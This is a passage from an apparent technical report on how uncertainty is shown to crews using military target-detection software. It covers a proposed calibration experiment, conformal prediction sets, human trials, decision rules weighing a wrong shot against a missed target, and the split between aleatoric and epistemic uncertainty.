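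A suitable experiment would give every crew the same images, boxes and labels and change only the score. With the earlier losses of 9 for a wrong shot and 1 for a missed target, the threshold for acting would be 0.9. Half the boxes could be hostile 95% of the time, above the threshold, and half 80% of the time, below it. Four groups of crews could each see a different display.

| Group | Score on boxes hostile 95% of the time | Score on boxes hostile 80% of the time | Average loss if crews follow the score |
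|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.13 |
| Underconfident | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| No score | – | – | depends on the crew's own judgement |

If crews defer to the score, their losses should differ between groups roughly as the table shows. If they ignore it, all four groups should do about equally well. If they combine it with what they can see, the differences would fall somewhere between. Comparing the other groups with the one that has no score would show whether a wrong score is worse than none.

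The experiment would need more participants than the soldier and drone-operator studies had. If crews with calibrated scores act on 30% of the non-hostile boxes and crews with inflated scores act on 45%, detecting the difference with 80% reliability takes about 160 independent decisions on non-hostile boxes in each group. But decisions by the same person resemble each other. If a fifth of the variation comes from differences between people and each person sees ten such boxes, each group needs about 45 people, or 180 across the four groups. To see ten non-hostile boxes among those that are hostile 80% of the time, each person must see 50 boxes of that kind, and so 100 boxes in total.

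To test the effect of time pressure separately, the same crews could judge some boxes within a few seconds and others without a limit, while monitoring a radio or a second screen. The display should draw the box before the crew has answered, as it would in a vehicle. Some targets should have no box, to test whether crews stop searching for themselves.

To test how crews respond when a familiar score becomes unreliable, an experiment could have them work for several weeks with a calibrated detector that makes few errors, then move them to simulated snow, where the scores stay high but accuracy falls. They should learn the outcomes as rarely and as late as they would in the field. The main measure would be how many wrong engagements they make before they begin to doubt the scores, compared with crews whose scores the software corrects or withdraws when the snow begins.

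## Prediction sets in place of a single score

A display could show a prediction set, such as "tank or truck", instead of "tank, 55%". The developer chooses the coverage in advance, which is the share of cases in which such a set contains the true label. Most developers build these sets by conformal prediction, a method that Vladimir Vovk and colleagues described in a 2005 book. The method works with any classifier, even one whose scores are badly calibrated.

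### Building a set

The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs some verified images that were not used in training. Suppose there are 19 of them and the target is 90%.

1. For each verified image, subtract the true label's score from 1. The result is the image's nonconformity score, which is high when the classifier scored the true label low.
2. Sort the 19 results from smallest to largest.
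3. Multiply 19 + 1 by 0.90, rounding up if necessary, which gives 18. The 18th smallest result is the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new image, list every label whose nonconformity score is 0.85 or less, which means every label scoring at least 0.15.

If the classifier scores a new image as tank 0.55, truck 0.30, bus 0.10 and car 0.05, the set is {tank, truck}.

If the new image is of the same kind as the 19, the nonconformity score of its true label is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 20th among the 20 scores. It therefore has an 18 in 20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the true label is in the set. This holds even if the classifier's scores are wrong, so a poor classifier still reaches 90%, but its sets contain more labels.

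The rank rule also sets a minimum sample size. A 90% target requires at least 9 verified images, a 95% target 19, and a 99% target 99. With eight images and a 90% target, the threshold would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which does not exist, so only the full list of labels guarantees the target coverage.

### What the 90% refers to

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the verified images and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This holds for random draws from a single source, but not when the verified images are from summer and the new one is from winter.

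Even then, the 90% is an average over all possible samples of 19. For any one sample, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting cut-off covers less than 80% of later images. With 1,000 images, coverage will usually be within 2 points of the target. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a stricter guarantee, that coverage reaches the target for all but a small fraction of samples. To be 95% sure of covering at least 90% of later images, a developer needs at least 29 verified images. With exactly 29, the cut-off has to be the largest of their nonconformity scores.

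The guarantee holds on average over many images, not for the particular image on the screen. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025) interprets a set {B, D} at the 95% level to mean that the patient has disease B or D with 95% probability. Hullman and colleagues warn against this reading, which resembles a common mistake about confidence intervals. Suppose 80 of 100 images get one-label sets, 78 of them correct, and the other 20 get two-label sets, 12 of which contain the true label. Coverage is 90%, but when a crew sees a two-label set, the chance that it contains the true label is only 60%.

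As with single scores, an average can hide differences between conditions. If four fifths of the images are taken by day, coverage of 95% by day and 70% at night averages 90%. A prediction set also cannot include a vehicle type that is missing from the classifier's list.

### Coverage in new conditions

When conditions change, there is a limit on how much coverage can fall:

coverage in the new conditions ≥ target − d

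Here d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the old and new conditions in the probability of any event that involves the nonconformity score. A score at or below the cut-off is one such event, so its probability can't fall by more than d. If a fifth of the images in the field are of a new kind and the rest are as before, d is at most 0.2, and a 90% target guarantees at least 70% coverage. If every image is in snow and the calibration images had none, d could be close to 1, and the bound would then guarantee nothing. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues published a more general bound in 2023, which allows for gradual drift.

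An army can't work out d without verified images from the new conditions, because the nonconformity score depends on the true label. Long and colleagues therefore assume the user already knows a limit on the size of the change. One of their models allows for a small movement in every score and an unlimited change in a few cases. Suppose a developer allows for nonconformity scores rising by up to 0.05, and for 5% of cases changing in any way. The developer would take the 19th smallest score, say 0.90, instead of the 18th, and add 0.05 to get 0.95. Every label with a confidence score of at least 0.05 now enters the set, so the example image gets the complete list, {tank, truck, bus, car}.

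Without such an allowance, coverage falls on corrupted images. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, calibrated sets on 25,000 clean photographs with a 95% target, then applied blur, snow and frost at the highest severity. They report, as an anecdotal finding, that coverage on the corrupted images was about 80%, which means four times as many misses as the target allows. Coverage fell even though the sets grew. For images that were hard for the network, the median set had 15 labels out of 1,000 on clean photographs and between 41 and 63 on corrupted ones.

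A prediction set grows only if the scores are spread across several labels. In the cloud tests described earlier, satellite-trained encoders gave many corrupted images a wrong label with a score above 0.9. The scores of all the other labels then add up to less than 0.1, so with a cut-off like the one in the example, the crew would see only the wrong label.

### Adapting the cut-off, and the data it takes

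Weighted conformal prediction applies the importance weighting described earlier to the verified images, so it needs unlabelled images from the new conditions but no new outcomes. Suppose 15 of the 19 images came from daytime and 4 from night, and the unit now works half its hours at night. Each day image gets a weight of 0.63 and each night image 2.38. A new night image also has a weight of 2.38, and the method must allow for the possibility that its nonconformity score is the largest. The 19 verified images therefore have 89% of the total weight. This is less than the 90% required, so the method lists every label, and reweighting cannot make up for having only four night images.

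Group-wise versions compute a separate cut-off for each group, such as day and night images, so they need at least 9 verified images in every group for a 90% target. Images can also be grouped by their true label. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026), a study of Parkinsonian disorders, applies the rank rule within each diagnosis and lets each diagnosis have its own target. With at least 99 verified images of buses, an army could require that 99% of buses get a set that includes "bus".

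Label-wise sets have an advantage over a single score because their 99% coverage for buses holds whether buses are common or rare, as long as buses look the same. But that 99% is the chance that a bus's set includes "bus", and the crew needs the chance that the label on the screen is right. Suppose a detector with two labels, "hostile" and "harmless", has 90% coverage for each. Of the hostile objects, 80% get {hostile}, 10% get both labels and 10% get {harmless}, and the reverse is true for harmless objects. If 100 of 2,000 objects are hostile, 80 hostile objects and 190 harmless ones get {hostile}, so a crew that trusts that set is right about 30% of the time.

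In trials with people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that sets built for equal coverage across groups made people's gains more unequal than ordinary sets did. People improved less on groups where the model was less accurate, and in some cases did worse than with no advice. The ordinary sets had unequal coverage but nearly the same average length for every group. If the same happened with day and night, equal coverage would give crews longer lists at night.

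Online versions adjust the cut-off after each outcome. A rule that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021 does this by updating a working miss rate, which starts at 0.10 for a 90% target. With a step size of 0.05, a first set that misses the true label lowers the rate to 0.055, which makes later sets larger, and one that contains it raises the rate to 0.105. Nine sets that contain the true label offset one that misses it, and over a long run coverage approaches 90% even if conditions keep changing. The rule needs a steady supply of recent outcomes, which armies seldom have. If a unit learns the truth only about the boxes it acted on, the long-run guarantee applies only to those boxes.

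### Trials with people

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) reported a trial with 450 paid volunteers, 50 in each of nine groups. The three tasks were to name everyday objects photographed from awkward angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, to identify the emotion in an online comment, and to identify the type of thing that a name in a sentence refers to. A third of the volunteers had no help, a third saw the model's three most likely labels, and a third saw a conformal set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage.

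People were more accurate with conformal sets than with three-label lists on all three tasks. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with three labels. The conformal sets were shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, and helped most when they contained a single label. People with conformal sets were the fastest group on two tasks, but people with no help were fastest on the emotion task. On two of the three tasks, the model's top label alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help.

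Cresswell and colleagues deliberately left out the scores and the order of the labels, so their trial compares one kind of list with another. It's good evidence that people notice and use the length of a list, but it doesn't test whether a list is better than a score.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to making that comparison. They had 600 people each label 16 photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. One group had no help. Another saw the network's top label with its softmax score, a third saw the top ten labels with scores, and a fourth saw a conformal set, listed in order of confidence but without scores. The table gives some of the estimated accuracies. "Hard" images are those for which the network gave the true label a low probability.

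| Images | Top label right | People shown top label and score | People shown ten labels and scores | People shown a set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, hard, shorter sets | 4 of 10 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Corrupted, easy | 20 of 20 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Corrupted, hard, shorter sets | 0 of 10 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Corrupted, hard, longer sets | 1 of 10 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

People were more accurate with scores on easy images and with prediction sets on hard ones, with an exception among clean hard images, where accuracy with sets fell to 53% when the sets were long, averaging about 51 labels. Without help, people correctly labeled 24% of the corrupted hard images that had shorter sets and 52% of those that had longer ones. On the corrupted images with longer sets, seeing the set did not improve their accuracy, and seeing a single label with a score reduced it.

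The researchers' choice of images favours the sets. A network can be perfectly calibrated over all images and still be wrong on nearly all of those picked because it scored the true label low. On the corrupted hard images, the sets contained the true label nine times in ten, compared with the 80% the researchers found more generally. A crew can't know beforehand which images are hard. On these figures, a set beats a top label with a score on corrupted images only if more than about a third of them are hard.

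*Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) reports another, much larger trial, which tested whether people should be free to choose a label outside the prediction set. In it, 2,751 people gave 194,407 answers, sorting noisy pictures into 16 categories. Some had to choose a label from the set, while others could also pick "Other" and name a label outside it. Those who had to choose from the set were consistently more accurate.

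The network in that trial was right 85% of the time and people on their own 76%, so restricting people to the network's suggestions was likely to help. In fog or snow, people could be more accurate than the network. The restriction would also prevent a crew from using its knowledge that a friendly column is on the road. When the true label is outside the set, a person who must choose from the set is certain to be wrong.

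Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, limit how often a prediction set leads people to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. They found that tighter limits on this harm lower overall accuracy. Their estimate of the harm needs only people's unaided answers, but it relies on an unverifiable assumption about how people would respond to other sets.

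*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) trains software to decide, for each image, whether to disclose information such as a prediction set. Its test on images reuses the answers that Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez collected, together with those of 145 people who had seen no set.

An army has to choose between prediction sets and recalibrated scores, but none of the three main trials compared them. Zhang and colleagues used raw softmax scores, which they considered well calibrated on clean photographs, and left the comparison with corrected scores to later work. The same verified images could be used to set a conformal cut-off or to fit a temperature, so neither option needs more of them.

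### The dispute over acting on a set

Hullman and colleagues object that a set doesn't show which member is more likely. With the cut-off of 0.15, an image scored tank 0.80 and bus 0.17 gets {tank, bus}, and so does an image scored tank 0.17 and bus 0.80. With calibrated scores and a threshold of 0.75, a crew would act on the first image and hold back on the second, but with only the sets it could not tell the two images apart.

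One-label sets have the same problem. If a classifier scores tank at 0.40 and six other labels at 0.10 each, only "tank" reaches the 0.15 cutoff, and the display shows {tank}, which looks like certainty. Adaptive versions of the method avoid this by adding up scores from the top label down, so an image with many weak alternatives gets a long list.

Hullman and colleagues conclude that there is no single best way to use a prediction set for a person who wants the lowest average loss. People may check a label they already had in mind against the set, use the set to narrow down what they look for, or treat all its members as equally likely. How well each approach works depends on what the person knows apart from the set. Someone who understood perfectly how images relate to labels would gain nothing from it.

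The best reply is a 2025 proof by Shayan Kiyani and colleagues about cautious decision makers. If a person knows only the set and its coverage, and wants the best result he can guarantee, he should choose the action whose worst outcome over the labels in the set is least bad. With the earlier losses of 9 for a wrong shot and 1 for a missed target, the worst loss for {tank, bus} is 9 if he fires and 1 if he holds, so he holds. For {tank}, he fires. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) develops a similar justification for cases where the outcome depends on the action taken, as when a vehicle's crew reveals itself only if somebody radios it.

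This reply is sound for a crew whose main concern is to avoid firing on civilians, but the rule ignores cases in which the true label is outside the set. If the object is a bus in 10% of the cases where the set is {tank}, firing has an expected loss of 0.9, the same as holding fire. If a wrong shot is assigned a loss of 99, the expected loss of firing is 9.9. The coverage target therefore has to rise with the loss assigned to a mistake, and so does the number of verified images.

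The rule also protects only against the worse error. If the vehicle might be about to destroy a friendly platoon, holding fire on a real tank could be assigned a loss of 10, against 9 for a wrong shot. Under the rule, the crew would then fire whenever the set is {tank, bus}, even for the image with a tank score of 0.17. If that image's scores are right, firing has an expected loss of about 7.5 and holding fire 1.7.

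### A crew with {tank, bus} on the screen

No trial described here tested people who had to answer in seconds. The volunteers who saw an object for 0.22 seconds could take as long as they liked to respond, and those in the 1,000-category trial took more than a minute per image on average.

A crew with time for another look could use the set {tank, bus} to check for features that separate the two, such as a turret or a row of windows, and stop considering trucks. An analyst with a queue of images could do the same. A crew without that time would learn from the set only that the software hasn't ruled out a bus, and a single "unconfirmed" mark would convey that with less to read.

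The length of a set is also a poor guide to danger. A crew can act on {tank, self-propelled gun, armoured personnel carrier} if only the enemy has vehicles of those types, but not on the shorter set {tank, bus}. Software could mark the sets in which every label is a permitted target. *Careful Judge* (2026) does something like this for other decisions, letting the model decide when the set has one label and sending the case to a person otherwise. In a turret, the person is already there and may have no better view than the camera.

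Ambiguous sets would lose their value as warnings if they appeared often. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* found that prediction sets for images of cervical cells reliably contained the true class but often included unlikely ones as well. Suppose an army lowers the cut-off for "bus" until 99% of buses get that label, and 40% of tanks then get it too. Among 950 tanks and 50 buses, about 380 tanks and perhaps 45 buses would appear as {tank, bus}. About nine in ten vehicles with that set would be tanks, so a crew might soon read {tank, bus} as "tank". Calibrated scores beside the labels, "tank 89%, bus 11%", would give the crew the actual odds. The tank score in this case is just below a threshold of 0.9.

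## Separating unclear inputs from unfamiliar ones

Even calibrated odds beside each label don't explain why the label is uncertain. Two boxes may both read "hostile, 50%" when one contains a blurred image of a vehicle type that is well represented in the training data and the other contains a sharp image of a type that is missing from it. Moving the drone closer would probably settle the first case but not the second. An analyst who recognises the new vehicle could settle the second, but the blurred image would give the analyst no more information than it gives the network.

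Doubt caused by something in the input, such as blur, is called aleatoric uncertainty, and more training data doesn't remove it. Doubt caused by gaps in what the model has learned is called epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) helped make this distinction standard in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, recommend taking a new picture when the object isn't visible and using a human or a better model when the object is unfamiliar.

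The distinction can change which box an analyst should open first. Suppose the label on a blurred box has a 35% chance of being wrong, and no one working from that image alone could get the chance below 30%. The label on a sharp but unfamiliar box has a 25% chance of being wrong, which could be cut to 5%. A list sorted by ordinary confidence scores puts the blurred box first, but the analyst can remove at most 5 points of error there, compared with 20 on the unfamiliar one. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) call the removable part regret and prove that software should choose which predictions to withhold by total uncertainty if the aim is to make few errors, by regret alone if it is to avoid removable errors, and by a weighted mix of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty if both matter.

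### The entropy split

The standard method measures uncertainty by entropy. For a question with two answers, one of which has probability p,

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at p = 0.5, where the answer is as uncertain as a coin toss, and 0 when p is 0 or 1. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The members' average entropy estimates the aleatoric part, and their disagreement estimates the epistemic part. The table shows this calculation for an ensemble of four networks.

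| Members' scores for "hostile" | Score displayed | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.90, 0.70, 0.30, 0.10 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The first three ensembles display the same score. In the first, every member's prediction indicates an ambiguous image, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, each member's prediction is almost certain, with an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits come from disagreement between members. The last ensemble's input might show a new vehicle that resembles a known one. If all four networks make the same mistake, the epistemic estimate is zero.

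Disagreement can also be defined precisely as mutual information, the amount that learning the true label would reveal about which network is right. The label would reveal nothing about the first ensemble, because all its members gave the same answer, but it would almost identify which member of the second is right. Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, warn that mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty only if the model's assumptions fit the real world.

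### Ways to estimate the parts, and their cost on board

Dropout at run time uses one network in place of the several full networks in a standard ensemble. The software runs that network many times on the same image, switching off a different random selection of its internal signals each time, and treats the results as an ensemble. Some ensembles, like the one Lehmann and colleagues tested under simulated cloud, need less computation because their several output layers share one network. But the outputs of those layers can differ only in how they use the information the shared network passes on.

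An evidential network estimates both kinds of uncertainty in a single pass. For each label, it produces something like a count of the evidence rather than a single probability. A 50% probability of "hostile" can come from fifty counts for and fifty against, which suggests an ambiguous image, or from no evidence at all, which suggests an unfamiliar one.

Distance methods summarise where each category's training images lie in the network's internal representation, then measure how far a new image is from every category. This distance estimates only epistemic uncertainty, so the software needs another measure for aleatoric uncertainty, such as the entropy of the ordinary scores.

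The table estimates the running time for the drone network described earlier, which took 0.18 seconds per image. The estimates assume that the passes run one after another.

| Method | Networks in memory | Passes per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 0.9 s |
| Dropout, 50 passes | 1 | 50 | 9 s |
| One network, several output layers | 1, plus small layers | 1 | slightly over 0.18 s |
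| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | about 0.18 s |
| Distance from training data | 1, plus a summary of each category | 1 | 0.18 s plus the comparison |

De Jong and colleagues used 50 passes in their tests. Fifty passes would take 9 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second travels 135 metres. A developer could use fewer passes, but the estimate would be noisier.

The methods that need little computation have other drawbacks. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet photographs. Evidential networks were better than the others at predicting which of their own labels were wrong, but they also got more labels wrong. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy. The distance methods needed extra verified images, and one of them also altered each image slightly before scoring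 it, which adds computation.

### Evidence that the parts can be told apart

The most direct tests change one kind of uncertainty and check whether only the matching estimate changes. De Jong and colleagues trained networks on 1% to 100% of the available data, which should change only the epistemic estimate. They then swapped the labels on a growing share of the training images, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, they measured how closely each estimate tracked the loss of accuracy in each test.

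| Estimate | Correlation with the change it should follow (ideal 1) | Size of correlation with the change it should ignore (ideal 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.999 | 0.947 |
| Epistemic | 0.974 | 0.015 |

The epistemic estimate behaved as it should, but the aleatoric estimate reacted almost as strongly to a shortage of training data as to wrong labels. On a smaller photograph collection, the aleatoric estimate rose as the networks were trained on more data. It could therefore be too low for an unfamiliar vehicle, and a crew might mistake a poor image of that vehicle for a clear one.

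The good result for the epistemic estimate may not carry over to a military detector. Developers with few images usually start from a network pretrained on a large public collection. When de Jong and colleagues did this with an ensemble of three networks, the epistemic estimates were very small, and each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the change it should have ignored. The tests also compare averages over whole datasets, so even a perfect result wouldn't guarantee that the split is right for an individual box on the operator's screen.

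*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026), a study of facial expressions, gives some evidence that software can separate unclear inputs from unfamiliar ones at the level of single images. Faces on which human judges disagreed mostly had high aleatoric estimates, while unfamiliar inputs mostly had high epistemic ones. The software could send the first group to a person and reject the second, which a single threshold on one score can't do. But the estimates overlapped a good deal. The aleatoric estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the judges' disagreement, and the epistemic estimate, which ideally would be uncorrelated with that disagreement, had a correlation of 0.59.

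*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a cleaner separation. In its tests, the epistemic estimate tracked the model's errors, while the aleatoric estimate was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric estimate matched human disagreement only where several people had labeled the same data, so an army copying the method would need several analysts to label each image.

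Mucsányi and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. For all 12 methods that produce both estimates from one set of predictions, the two estimates had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. At 0.99, a crew shown both numbers would see almost the same ranking twice.

### What a high correlation proves

De Jong and colleagues, like Paplhám and colleagues, object that the two true uncertainties may be correlated. If an army has few images of vehicles in fog, for example, foggy images will be both unclear and unfamiliar, and good estimates of the two uncertainties should rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and estimated that ImageNet itself accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, well below what they found.

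De Jong and colleagues also point out that Mucsányi and colleagues used pretrained networks on ImageNet. Pretraining may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, where de Jong and colleagues say the networks were trained from scratch, the correlation was at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found two nearly independent estimates. The epistemic estimate came from a distance method and the aleatoric estimate from an ordinary network's scores, and their correlation was only 0.15. Using a separate tool for each estimate therefore looks more promising than splitting one ensemble's predictions, and it needs less computing power on a drone.

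### Whether the epistemic estimate flags unfamiliar inputs

The distance method in that pair was also the best at telling altered photographs from normal ones. But Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it on the same alterations at the same severity, and it no longer led at the next severity level. Another distance method came last, ranking an altered photograph above a normal one 67.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the ensembles and similar methods, the disagreement measure was often not the best signal.

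This test counts a blurred photograph of a known object as unfamiliar, whereas the crew in the opening example would call it unclear. Both descriptions can be right. Training on blurred images could help a network that has never seen a blurred tank, but it can't restore the detail that the blur destroys. The confusion matters little to the crew, because a closer look removes both kinds of doubt. It matters more to developers, because a method that scores well on blurred photographs may still fail to flag a new type of vehicle as unfamiliar.

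In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) used two collections of small images, left three categories out of training, and checked whether the aleatoric or the epistemic estimate better identified images from those categories. The aleatoric estimate often did better. Larger networks were better at identifying the new categories, but the epistemic share of their uncertainty fell to about 20%. A warning that fires above a fixed epistemic value would therefore need a new threshold whenever the developer changes the network.

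Choosing a particular method doesn't reliably solve the problem either, because studies disagree about which works best. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro (2022) found that ensembles separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty best, and that the aleatoric estimate was unreliable on unfamiliar data. Flipout, which adds random variation to a network's weights, produced no epistemic uncertainty at all. In the later tests by de Jong and colleagues, Flipout had the lowest average separation error on four small datasets, ahead of ensembles.

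### Limits built into the formula

Part of the problem is that with two labels, the total uncertainty can't exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric part is 1 bit, the epistemic part must be zero. A badly blurred image of an unknown vehicle should get a high value for each, but the formula doesn't allow both to be high.

Christensen and colleagues show that small, confident ensembles also have a limit on how much of their uncertainty the formula can attribute to disagreement. Suppose three of four networks give "hostile" a score of 1 and the fourth gives it 0.90. The display shows 0.975, and the total uncertainty is 0.169 bits. All the doubt comes from one network, yet the formula attributes 0.117 bits to the image and only 0.051 bits, or 30% of the total, to disagreement. They prove that, with two labels, no other four scores with the same total can give disagreement a larger share. With ten networks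 the limit rises to about 52%, but this takes more than twice the computation. A crew using a small ensemble could therefore see "mostly unclear" on almost every high-scoring box, whatever the reason for the doubt.

*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that disagreement measures how far the predictions diverge, not how much knowledge the model lacks. For example, an evidential network with no evidence treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which is the closest it can come to expressing complete ignorance. Yet the formula gives it only 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty and 0.72 bits of aleatoric. The highest epistemic value, 1 bit, goes to an ensemble in which half the members give an answer a probability of 1 and the other half give it a probability of 0.

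### Disputes over the definition

Other critics say the distinction itself is unclear. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many different quantities, including the noise in the data, the spread of a model's predictions and the doubt that would remain after unlimited training. They would instead measure uncertainty as the loss a person expects after choosing the best available action.

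This changes the result for a crew with losses of 9 for a wrong shot and 1 for a missed target. Entropy is highest at a score of 0.50, where holding fire has an expected loss of 0.5. But at 0.90, either action has an expected loss of 0.9, so the crew has the most to gain from further information there. Suppose that two networks give a score of 1.00 and two give 0.80. If the crew could find out which pair was right, it would fire in the first case, with no expected loss, and hold fire in the second, with an expected loss of 0.8, for an average of 0.4. Disagreement therefore accounts for 0.5 of the 0.9, or 56%, compared with 23% under the entropy formula.

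Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more training data removes, contradicts the usual formula for it. Suppose a new vehicle is equally likely to be enemy or friendly, and the training images never include it. The formula gives 1 bit of uncertainty, all of it epistemic. A million more images of other vehicles wouldn't reduce that uncertainty, but one verified sighting would remove it.

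A defender can reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that this fixes the definition, but only if people state which data they mean. The fix is useful to an army because a high epistemic value would then indicate a need for images from a particular place or of a particular vehicle, rather than more footage in general.

Young's other result is harder to answer. It concerns ensembles whose members fit their training data exactly, which is close to how developers train them. Such members' disagreement about a new input depends on the size of the random numbers each network started with. Doubling those numbers quadruples the variance of the predictions, although the networks have learned nothing different about the vehicle. When training instead leads every member to the same answer, disagreement falls to zero even if real uncertainty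 remains.

In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) try to settle such arguments by measurement. They took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, so they could calculate the correct amount of each uncertainty and compare the estimates from 17 methods with it. Two methods based on Gaussian processes came closest. Most of the others tracked the spread of plausible answers but missed errors that the model makes consistently, like that of the four networks that all gave 0.99. The tests involved predicting numbers from tables of data, so the ranking may not hold for images.

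Paplhám and colleagues conclude that developers should state which decision an estimate of epistemic uncertainty is meant to support. They compared 14 methods, and some of the best at one task were among the worst at another. The tasks can conflict. For example, a tank in unusual paint looks unlike the training images, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs should flag it. But if the network still labels it correctly, an analyst who checks it gains nothing.

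### Showing two parts to a crew

None of the experiments described here showed people the two parts separately. The soldiers in the study by Gardony and colleagues saw one moving threat estimate. The researchers presented it as a way to show the software's epistemic uncertainty, but it became more accurate as the figure came closer, and doubt that shrinks with a better view is mostly aleatoric. They also mention that software could reject its own label when epistemic uncertainty is too high. The crew would then see a box marked "unknown", with no second number to interpret.

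A two-part display could instead show the remedy, with "unclear: get closer" on one box and "unfamiliar: ask an analyst" on another. Whether that helps depends on how often the marks are right. Suppose that of 100 boxes with a 50% score, 80 are blurred images of known vehicles and 20 are sharp images of unknown ones. Without marks, a crew that takes a closer look at every box chooses the wrong remedy for the 20 unknown vehicles. If the software marks 60% of the unknown vehicles as unfamiliar, but also 20% of the blurred ones, the crew sends 16 blurred boxes to an analyst who can't help and takes a closer look at 8 unknown vehicles, for a total of 24 wrong remedies. With this mix of boxes, the marks reduce the number of wrong remedies only if the software marks unknown vehicles as unfamiliar at more than four times the rate of blurred ones.

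As with a single score, the crew may know things the network doesn't, so they might still identify a box marked "unclear" without moving closer, unless the mark discourages them from trying. De Jong and colleagues advise against using these estimates in high-stakes decisions until developers have defined both terms for the particular use, explained them to users, and tested the system in that setting.
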